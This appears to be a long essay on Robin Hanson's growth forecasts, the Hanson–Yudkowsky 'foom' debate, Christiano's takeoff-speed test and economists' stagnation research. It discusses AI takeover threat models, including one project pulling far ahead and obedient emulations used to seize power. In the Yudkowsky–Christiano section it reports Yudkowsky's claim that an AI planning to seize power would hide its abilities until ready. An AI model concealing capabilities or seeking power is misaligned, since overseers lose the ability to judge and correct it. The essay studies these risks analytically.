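Hanson wrote both papers as a postdoctoral fellow in health policy at Berkeley's School of Public Health, from 1997 to 1999. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity built on the Johnson & Johnson fortune, paid for the fellowship, and Hanson thanks it in the machine-intelligence paper. The foundation had no evident stake in AI. Berkeley is close to Silicon Valley, but there is no sign that money from Silicon Valley supported either paper.

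### George Mason's economics

In 1999 Hanson joined the economics department at George Mason University in Virginia, where he works in the building that houses the Center for Study of Public Choice. Public choice applies economics to politics. Its practitioners assume that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests, much as people do in markets, and work out what laws and policies will result. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the approach in Virginia in the early 1960s, and Buchanan, who later taught at George Mason, won the Nobel prize in economics for it in 1986.

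This tradition has its own libertarian leanings and donors. The most prominent donor is Charles Koch, whose fortune comes from a Kansas company in oil refining and other heavy industry, and who has long supported free-market centres at George Mason. A libertarian economist could therefore have formed those views without Silicon Valley's influence.

Hanson arrived at George Mason after writing the first versions of both growth papers, so the department can't have prompted them. But he already had links to academic libertarianism. The Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organization associated with George Mason, gave him a fellowship in 1993, and the Cato Journal, published by a libertarian think tank, printed his article on health insurance in 1994. These links make it hard to attribute his trust in markets to the Extropians alone.

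That trust shows more in the essay than in the growth model. In the 1994 essay, Hanson considered a ban on uploads and argued that it would only delay them, since some country would eventually allow them. The 1998 model has no government that could restrict copying or tax its proceeds. Many textbook growth models also leave out government, but the omission matters more here because voters might want to ban the workforce being modeled.

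His new colleagues did not share the Extropians' enthusiasms. Hanson enjoyed long conversations with the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen, but complained that they lacked a "can-do engineering spirit and gee-whiz techie gossip". At a lunch that Wescott attended, Hanson asked why academics did not pay more attention to his ideas. Caplan replied that they would accept one weird idea from an otherwise normal economist, but that Hanson had seven or more.

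### Oxford, the blog and later money

Hanson worked at George Mason, but much of his audience was elsewhere. He became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford until it closed in 2024. Hanson wrote about economics, hidden motives and the future on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky also contributed for a time. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else since about 2008.

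This readership overlapped with the old mailing list's. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans 2023) traces rationalism, effective altruism and modern thinking about AI risk back to the Extropians. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Hanson depended on Silicon Valley culture for his audience from 1994 onwards, even after he had tenure.

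In May 2015 Hanson sent a proposal entitled *Detailed Description of "AI as Software Broad Analysis"* (Hanson 2015) to the Future of Life Institute, a charity to which Elon Musk had given $10 million. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, then supported the work for three years, with a budget of about $80,000 a year before overheads. This grant came long after Hanson's earlier papers and played no part in them.

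Such support did not turn Hanson into an advocate of imminent takeoff. On the Future of Life Institute's own podcast, he argued that excitement about AI had returned roughly every 30 years and that earlier enthusiasts had expected too much too soon. He also thought the latest boom was past its peak, a forecast that turned out to be wrong over the following years. A researcher trying to please funders who worried about powerful AI would not have made that forecast.

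### The TESCREAL critique

The best-known attack on this network comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Jacobin, 2025). Transhumanists want to enhance people through technology, singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, cosmists hold views close to the Extropians', and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

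Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the attempt to build human-level AI, and that their values descend from eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses this argument to criticize the AI safety movement for relying on eugenicists' ideas of intelligence and for promising a utopia that leaves out Black and other marginalized people. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres adds that people who welcome advanced AI and people who dread it share these origins.

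Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* begins with a 1996 message to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom has since apologized. The message shows what a member could post there, but it is not evidence about Hanson's views.

Hanson belonged to several of the communities in the acronym, and parts of his work are open to the criticism. He expects most emulations to be copies of about 1,000 unusually capable people, and everyone else to lose their place in the labour market. He presents this as a forecast of what competition would produce, and in his book he assumes that societies will fail to prevent outcomes that many people would regret. But he also made value judgements in the 1994 essay, where he urged researchers to hasten uploading and argued that poverty would not be bad from the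 copies' point of view because they had chosen to multiply. A reader who rejects those values has good reason to reject the advice, but the growth formula contains no such judgements.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them. Brennan draws a comparison with Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech but disagree about most other things. Torres's own career shows how little an affiliation can reveal. Torres was once a longtermist, and in 2019 was one of Hanson's 13 co-authors on a paper about the long-term future of civilization.

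Brennan's distinction fits Hanson well. Hanson shared the Extropians' premise that machines would eventually do human work, so his agreement adds little independent support for it. His calculation of what would follow is a separate contribution, because economists can check the algebra even if they think the premise is absurd.

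## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson's longest argument about takeoff was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared his premise that machines would eventually do human work. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and wrote alongside Hanson on Overcoming Bias. They argued there in June 2008 and again, at much greater length, from November. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

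Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expected very fast change. Hanson thought the economy would take a few years at most to move into its next growth mode, in which it would double monthly. Yudkowsky thought a machine able to redesign itself might bring change even faster than that.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed on how many people and firms would share in the change. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. The difference matters because competition and law can still constrain many firms advancing together to some extent, but if one project gets far ahead of everyone else, everyone's future depends on the goals its programmers gave the machine.

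### Yudkowsky's case for one runaway project

Yudkowsky thought past growth rates were a poor guide to what would follow once an AI could rewrite its own code, because such an AI would improve the inventor as well as the inventions. Yudkowsky argued that the inventor had stayed the same throughout the growth Hanson had studied. Natural selection designs animals, but animals almost never change how natural selection works. People invent sciences and technologies, but with brains built like those of the first farmers.

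Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps partly because one advance often opens the way to others. Farming led to surpluses, which supported full-time specialists, and to debt records, which led to writing. A single insight can also make a whole class of problems easier, as calculus did, and a team with such an insight into intelligence could move far ahead of teams without it.

Yudkowsky's central argument concerns feedback, and he illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms, and k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. When k is below 1, the reaction levels off. At k = 1.0006, the value the physicists reached, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. A tiny change in the reactor was enough to turn a reaction that levelled off into one that kept growing.

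The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement. If a gain of size g leads to a further gain of k × g, then another of k × k × g, and so on, the total is g ÷ (1 − k) as long as k is below 1. Yudkowsky's example is a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) that makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to look for more savings. If k is 0.2, it ends up only 25% faster. If k were 0.9, it would end up 200% faster, and if k were 1 or more, the gains would have no limit.

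Press coverage of Eurisko had helped draw Hanson to Silicon Valley. The program could revise even the rules it used to revise its rules, but its progress stalled. Yudkowsky argued that its changes were either blind or produced by simple procedures, so each improvement led to too few others. This is plausible, but he offered the explanation after the fact, and nobody in 2008 could measure k for a program before running it.

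High returns alone do not put one project ahead, because most projects get most of their progress from outside. If a firm creates only 1% of the advances it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought an AI would escape this limit by doing more and more of the research itself. He also doubted that trade would protect people. Even if several AIs advanced at the same pace and traded improvements, he argued, human brains could not install those improvements, and the AIs might reach a bargain that left humanity out.

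### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool. It owns tools that help improve one another and plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for improving computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and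 users accumulates.

Yudkowsky answered that a mouse helps people type up their ideas but does little for the hidden mental work of coming up with them. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of that work his tools could affect, the gain would be 2% instead of the expected 20%. On this view, Engelbart failed because k was far below 1, so his failure is weak evidence about a machine that improves its own thinking.

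Hanson's other main point was that innovations leak to rivals. He listed conditions that determine how far a winner can get ahead, such as whether quality depends on a few big choices, whether firms need each other's products and how easily they can copy one another. He argued that humans left chimpanzees behind because useful genes cannot cross between species, while farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could learn from them.

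Hanson considered the case of brain emulations. He argued that dozens of groups would try to create one once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader might earn trillions of dollars but would still have competitors.

However, a lead matters more when everything moves faster. Yudkowsky imagined a team that produced working emulations one day before its rivals, on hardware that ran them at 10,000 times human speed. In that day, each emulation could do about 27 years of work. Hanson thought such stories exaggerated how independent a small group could be. He reposted part of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, in which he complained that futurists imagine self-sufficient tribes even though modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour.

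### Which evidence counts

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed at a more basic level about how to reason about something new. Hanson relied on concepts that thousands of researchers had used for decades to understand growth and innovation. Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts about "optimization", the ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones.

Hanson tried to test the rival theory that improvements to the inventor matter most. If it were true, he reasoned, the greatest accelerations should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next greatest with cells, sex, writing and science. The fossil record did not clearly show this pattern. Writing also seemed unlikely to have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much.

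Yudkowsky had not thought of deriving such predictions, and he argued that population is a poor measure of progress in design, because wolves that hunt 20% better but burn 10% more energy may end up fewer in number. He said his theory supported only rough conclusions. For example, computer chips had improved at the pace of human engineers, so engineers who thought a million times faster ought to improve them more quickly.

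Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to justify his confidence. This objection has force because Yudkowsky's argument gives no value for k. But researchers had tested Hanson's concepts only in economies where humans did the inventing, and the dispute was about what would happen when AI did it.

Yudkowsky also suggested that economists treat discovery as a black box. Hanson and a commenter pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, including a 1998 model by Martin Weitzman in which new ideas come from combining old ones, and he retracted the suggestion. Jones's 1995 idea equation belongs to the same literature and offers a way to quantify Yudkowsky's question.

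### Shulman, Miller and the fear of a race

Two guests pressed Hanson on his own scenario of emulations. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued that the first team to run an emulated engineer for less than a human wage would put it to work on better emulations. In his model,

growth of s = h × e

where s is the accumulated research on emulation, h is the team's hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. If e rises in proportion to s, research grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware cuts a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. If e rises faster than that, the model reaches infinity in finite time. So Shulman expected a government or firm that seized a large stock of computers to set off an explosion. The result depends on how e responds to more research, for which he had no data.

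Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. If a firm can rent out an emulated engineer for $100 an hour, it gives up $100 for every hour it uses that engineer itself, so its research costs as much as anyone else's. Shulman replied that keeping the technology in-house could be far more profitable, because selling it would mean losing sole control of it.

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, supported Hanson on a related point, arguing that a rival with a worse design could still raise all the money it needed if investors expected it to eventually make a profit. Shulman answered that this assumes courts could still enforce the debts, and that no government would let such a firm stay private anyway.

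Shulman also asked Hanson to suppose that Google's servers hold millions of emulated copies of a programmer called Alice, and that a new programming language makes them all obsolete. If the Alices resist eviction, Shulman argued, their human owners may lose their capital. But if someone can control the Alices well enough to make them accept eviction, that person could use an equally obedient population to take over the world. Hanson rejected the second claim. He replied that owners could disable hardware remotely, replace workers gradually or choose emulations with a peaceful record, and he did not think these measures came anywhere near the control needed to take over the world.

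The economists Hanson and Miller disagreed about the danger of war. Hanson asked whether any social scientist found it plausible that a leading power would kill everyone else to control the future's resources, a view he attributed to Shulman. Shulman said he had been misread. Miller answered that he did find it plausible. He expected America and China to face a prisoner's dilemma in which both would prefer to go slowly, but each would gain by taking risks to win.

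Hanson warned that expecting a total war over any large technology can cause one. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen when sharing keeps rivals level and secrecy lets one pull ahead. He thought AI was different because a single discovery might let its owner take over, even if everyone had shared everything until then.

### From chain reactions to returns on investment

The two debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists had. In a post called *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson reported that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He now thought the key question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general design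 of minds would be.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put his side in more economic terms. The central quantity became the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains when it spends its intelligence on better hardware or better algorithms. He set out three possibilities:

| Return, k | Name | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
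| Below 1 | Fizzle | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power | Life goes on much as before |
| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | Any one AI contributes little beside billions of people | The whole economy speeds up gradually |
| Well above 1, with quick reinvestment | Explosion | An AI can improve its own hardware and algorithms | One system pulls far ahead |

He attributed roughly the second view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.

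The paper also improved the reactor analogy by separating the size of the return from the time it takes to arrive. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the Chicago reactor came out late, and without them k would have been below 1, so the reaction took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled in a tenth of a second. An AI that can improve by rewriting software or renting existing servers is like the faster reactor, while one that must wait for new chip factories can grow only as fast as people build them.

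Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*, so better brains did not seem to become exponentially harder to evolve. But evolution was improving those brains from outside, so this evidence does not show how well a mind can improve itself.

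Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem and asked each side to write down the returns it assumed, so that some could be ruled out using historical evidence. He also challenged Hanson's use of trends by citing the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical pattern can fail once the behaviour behind it changes.

### Christiano's test by doublings of output

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) made the dispute more measurable. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That pattern is now a common definition of slow takeoff. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

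A takeoff would count as "slow" even if annual growth went from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and then 100%, because output would more than double in the four years before the final one. It would count as fast if growth stayed at 3%, rose to 30% for one year and then passed 100%.

Christiano reasoned that a slightly weaker AI usually comes before a very powerful one and would already transform the economy. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano had taken over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson but still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

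Yudkowsky replied in 2021, in notes that open his published conversation with Christiano. He expected output to grow by about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulators could keep useful systems such as self-driving cars out of the economy, and that an AI planning to seize power would hide its abilities until it was ready. He also argued that a technology can be nearly complete and still have almost no effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world.

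Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that evolution had neglected. Companies do select AI systems for usefulness and would be unlikely to miss an easy tenfold improvement. This weakens the chimpanzee analogy considerably, though a company can only select for abilities it knows how to produce.

The test has a serious drawback, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected fairly steady growth until quite late. They eventually found something to bet on, whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky on the pace of progress in mathematics, but it is little evidence about whether one project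 will get far ahead of the rest.

### The two forecasts in late 2026

World output is still growing at about its old rate, so Christiano's test remains undecided. Several expectations from the 2008 debate are easier to judge.

Both men had discussed AI mainly as something programmers would write by hand, with a few big insights and many small ones. Companies instead train large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky had expected computers to be more powerful than anyone knew how to use, and had asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could outrun society. Training needs so much computing power that it is unlikely to start in a basement. Progress also depends on building chip factories and power stations, which corresponds to the slow part of Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. Better algorithms loosen this limit by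 getting more out of each chip.

Douglas Lenat, Eurisko's creator, believed that a program needs a huge stock of knowledge before it can learn well, a theory Hanson had found plausible. Lenat spent decades having people enter common-sense facts into a system called Cyc. The importance of data partly supports his theory, but the successful systems learned their knowledge from text.

Hanson's view that rivals would stay close has held up better. Several companies in America and China build models of broadly similar ability, and a lead usually lasts months. Most leading models are based on one published design, the transformer, and researchers move between companies, whereas Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to have little in common. He had also pointed out that software firms often rent out their products while keeping the code private. AI companies do this with their models, but competitors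 have caught up anyway.

This is only partial evidence against a local takeoff, because Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research without people. Laboratories already give their models part of that work. If the models come to do all of it, a lead of a few months could be worth much more than it is now.

Yudkowsky was closer to right about generality. Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* suggested that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation. Today one model can hold such a conversation, write programs and prove theorems. Hanson also guessed that brain emulations would come before hand-coded AI, and machine learning has far outpaced brain emulation. But general models improved through a long series of commercial releases, which is more like the gradual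 process Hanson and Christiano described than a jump from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

### What they have said since

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone against Hanson's view even more than he himself had predicted. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, writing that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone would die. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the warning in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument depends less on the speed of self-improvement than on the way companies grow AI systems through training, without being able to choose the systems' goals.

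Hanson remained unpersuaded. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and could use the resources elsewhere in the meantime. In his March 2023 post *AI Risk, Again*, he broke the foom scenario into a chain of unlikely steps: one system has to find a way to improve itself far faster than its rivals can, its owners have to miss what is happening, and its goals have to turn against them.

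Hanson did suggest that year, in *Foom Liability*, that as a precaution owners should pay extra damages if their AI caused harm after showing warning signs such as deceiving them or changing its values. He also came to describe advanced AIs as humanity's descendants. A 2023 interview listed in *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* is headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers".

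## The economics of stagnation in the 2010s

While Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast machines might transform the economy, most economists who wrote about the long-run future were trying to explain why growth had become so slow. Output per hour in American business has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), but it grew by only 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour doubles in 33 years at the first rate and in 47 years at the second. Nordhaus devised tests for a coming singularity and hoped they could also be used to track whether growth was stagnating or accelerating.

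### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, published *The Great Stagnation* in 2011. Median family income in America more than doubled between 1947 and 1973, after inflation, but rose by only about 22% over the next 31 years. Cowen argued that the country had been living off "low-hanging fruit", meaning easy gains that could be made only once. It had settled free land, put the big inventions of the late 19th century to use, and educated millions of clever children who would once have left school early. In 1900 about 6% of young Americans finished high school, whereas most do now.

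Cowen thought the internet was a real advance, but that it gave people a lot of free enjoyment and created few jobs or taxable incomes. He did not think stagnation would last forever, and he wrote in the book's subtitle that America will "(eventually) feel better".

### Gordon's great inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was gloomier. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he pointed out that there was almost no growth before 1750 and suggested that the rapid progress since then might be a unique episode. Hanson had looked at the same history and expected another, faster growth mode.

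Gordon's case rests on how much the inventions of the late 19th century changed daily life. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water took about a century to spread, and many of their benefits can't be repeated. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has hardly sped up since. Gordon asked readers whether they would give up indoor toilets and carry their water in from outside to keep every gadget invented since 2002, and he expected nobody to say yes.

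In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon estimated that US total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised growth to 1.03% a year for a decade, after which it fell to 0.40%. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, and he expected ageing, debt, inequality and stalled progress in education to make most people's incomes grow more slowly than that. He expected gradual gains from AI because he thought firms used much of their new data analysis to take customers from one another.

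### Summers and weak demand

In 2013, Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary, revived the term "secular stagnation," which Alvin Hansen had coined in the 1930s. In Summers's account, an economy can stagnate without a shortage of inventions if people want to save a lot and firms want to invest little. Full employment might then require an interest rate of −3% after inflation. If inflation is 2% and central banks cannot push rates much below zero, the lowest rate they can deliver is about −2% after inflation. Borrowing stays too expensive, some savings go unspent, and output falls short of what the economy could produce. If that goes on for years, the unemployed lose skills and firms build less, so potential output shrinks too.

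Summers attributed weak investment partly to the technology industry. He noted in 2014 that WhatsApp was worth more than Sony and had needed almost no capital to reach that value. By January 2017, Nordhaus thought the demand-side explanation for stagnation looked less plausible for America because of the new government's economic plans.

### Stagnation in Silicon Valley

The idea of stagnation also had supporters in Silicon Valley. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, argued in *The End of the Future* (2011) that progress outside computing had largely stopped. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, used the slogan "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." Thiel blamed regulation and a loss of ambition more than ideas running out. This explanation suited his work as an investor, since it meant there were still people worth backing.

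Thiel was also a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute and an original backer of OpenAI, so he was funding work on takeoff while telling audiences that technology had stalled. The two positions are compatible if AI is an exception to the stagnation, but they make it hard to treat the stagnation thesis as outsiders' response to Silicon Valley.

Cowen dedicated *The Great Stagnation* to Thiel and the economist Michael Mandel, and in 2018 the Thiel Foundation gave $1 million to start Cowen's grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Gordon's and Summers's arguments about stagnation do not seem to come from Thiel. Gordon had already argued in 2000 that computers did not measure up to the great inventions, and Summers was drawing on Hansen.

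### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Cowen and Gordon mostly told histories. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the slowdown at its source. They define

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

If a million researchers produce 2% growth, and a generation later the same growth takes two million, research productivity has halved. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, so money spent on laboratory equipment is counted as the number of people it could have hired. The growth models popular at the time assumed that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep growth going forever.

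The assumption is far from true for the American economy as a whole. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity fell 41-fold.

Defenders of the assumption replied to evidence like this that a bigger economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each one may not have grown. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products, beginning with computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971 (Moore's law), a steady growth rate of 35% a year. To measure research effort, the economists added up research spending by 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide, using patents to estimate the share of each firm's research that concerned semiconductors. By 2014 effort was 18 times its 1971 level. If each researcher had stayed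 as productive, the number of transistors on a chip would have been growing 18 times as fast by then.

The figure of 18 depends on what counts as chip research, and reasonable alternatives give figures from 8 to 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

| Case | Period | Research productivity, change per year | Years to halve | β |
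|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – |
| Sales of 469 listed firms | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

β, as in the idea equation, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Chips have a low β even though their research productivity fell quickly, because the fall came with an enormous amount of progress.

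Research productivity also fell in most of the other cases. For crop yields it fell by roughly 5% a year, though it rose on one of the two measures for cotton. In cancer research, each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. That decline followed a decade of improvement, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

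Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. Chips became tens of millions of times denser, and it seems odd to call research less productive because each further doubling takes more people. In absolute terms, a chip researcher in 2014 added over 150,000 times as much density as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede part of this and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question for the economics of growth, since living standards are usually compared in percentages, but it is narrower than the original title suggests.

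The cause is also less certain than the decline. Firms may be spending more of their research budgets on protecting their market position, or governments may be paying for too little basic science, and AI would not obviously fix either problem.

Three of the paper's four authors were at Stanford, but the work relied little on money from Silicon Valley, where the university is located. The Alfred Sloan Foundation and the European Research Council supported it. Bloom and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with the economist Alex Tabarrok, had welcomed a draft in a 2016 post titled *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation*.

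### Why the finding cuts both ways

Research productivity that halves every 13 years seems to be evidence against takeoff. Bloom and colleagues suggest explaining the decline with semi-endogenous growth theory, in which the long-run growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year, so a β of 3.4 implies long-run technology growth of about 1.3% a year.

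If AI made research effort ten times as large overnight, and effort then kept growing at its old rate, growth in technology would jump and then fade. Technology would end up about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been (10 raised to the power 1 ÷ 3.4). A thousandfold increase in effort would make it about 7.6 times as advanced.

The same formula implies much faster growth if AI systems could do all of the research and their number grew by 50% a year. Technology would then grow by 50 ÷ 3.4, or about 15% a year, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as before.

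The outcome therefore depends on how much of research AI can take over, and how quickly. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate this question. Clancy, an economist, supposes that invention requires many tasks, all of them essential, and that each task needs 1% more hours of work every year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they displace can supply the extra hours on the remaining tasks. Growth then stays at 2% however long the automation continues, which is roughly what happened in the 20th century. For growth to speed up, machines must take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

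Besiroglu, an AI researcher, replies that earlier machines each replaced a small part of the work and required costly changes to everything around them. One AI system could take over many tasks at once, and investors can add computing power far faster than a country can add scientists. The research-productivity data can't settle this, because people did all the research it covers.

### The productivity J-curve

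In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson interpreted the weak productivity figures more hopefully. They argued that a general-purpose technology, one that can change almost every industry as electricity did, produces gains only after firms have reorganized around it. Statisticians count what firms spend on that reorganization but miss most of the value it creates.

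Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to retraining staff and redesigning its processes, so it makes only 90 units. Official productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers have built something useful. When they finish, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Official productivity jumps by a third, which overstates the gain because the figures leave out the earlier work that made it possible. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

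Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would make American TFP 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. This correction is large, but too small to imply that research productivity stayed constant. Even if true TFP growth in the 2000s had been double the official rate, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold, instead of 41-fold.

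During the dip in the productivity J-curve, it is hard to tell whether firms are still absorbing a useful technology or the technology does little, because productivity figures are weak in both cases. If the J-curve theory is right, productivity must eventually rise.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Economists' estimates of generative AI's effect mostly fell within the range of the stagnation debate. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, circulated the first draft of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) in April of that year. The paper estimates the gain in TFP by multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving, a calculation simple enough to do by hand. This formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which implies that if tasks that make up 1% of the economy become 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1%.

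In the draft, AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use in 23% of those within ten years:

20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy

Experiments with writers and customer-service staff suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs, and labour is about 57% of total costs:

27% × 57% = 15.4% saved

Multiplying the two results gives 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then cut the ten-year figure to below 0.55% because the experiments covered easy tasks, in which workers can learn from clear examples of success. The numbers in the final version are slightly lower.

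Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) said a gain of 0.71 percentage points would be plausible, then explained that Acemoglu meant a tenth of that per year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* complains that he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside its most important channels. The obvious ones are new products and faster science, and the whole argument about takeoff depends on faster science. His inputs were also shaky. The 23% came from a computer vision study, and the savings came from models of 2020 to 2022, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

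Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. A gap that large does not require radically different assumptions, because the formula multiplies its inputs. If the share of tasks, the profitable fraction and the saving were each a little over twice what Acemoglu assumed, the result would be ten times as large.

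They also used a simpler method, estimating AI's effect if it matched earlier technologies. The computer boom in America suggests an extra 0.8 points of growth a year, and the spread of electricity in Europe suggests 1.3. *Miracle or Myth?*, from the OECD, gives a lower estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth.

Added to productivity growth of 2% a year, the highest of these figures would shorten the time productivity takes to double from 35 years to about 21. None of the figures is close to explosive growth, and the formula could not have produced explosive growth, because it adds up one round of cost savings and leaves out any feedback from better technology to research.

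### The figures for 2026

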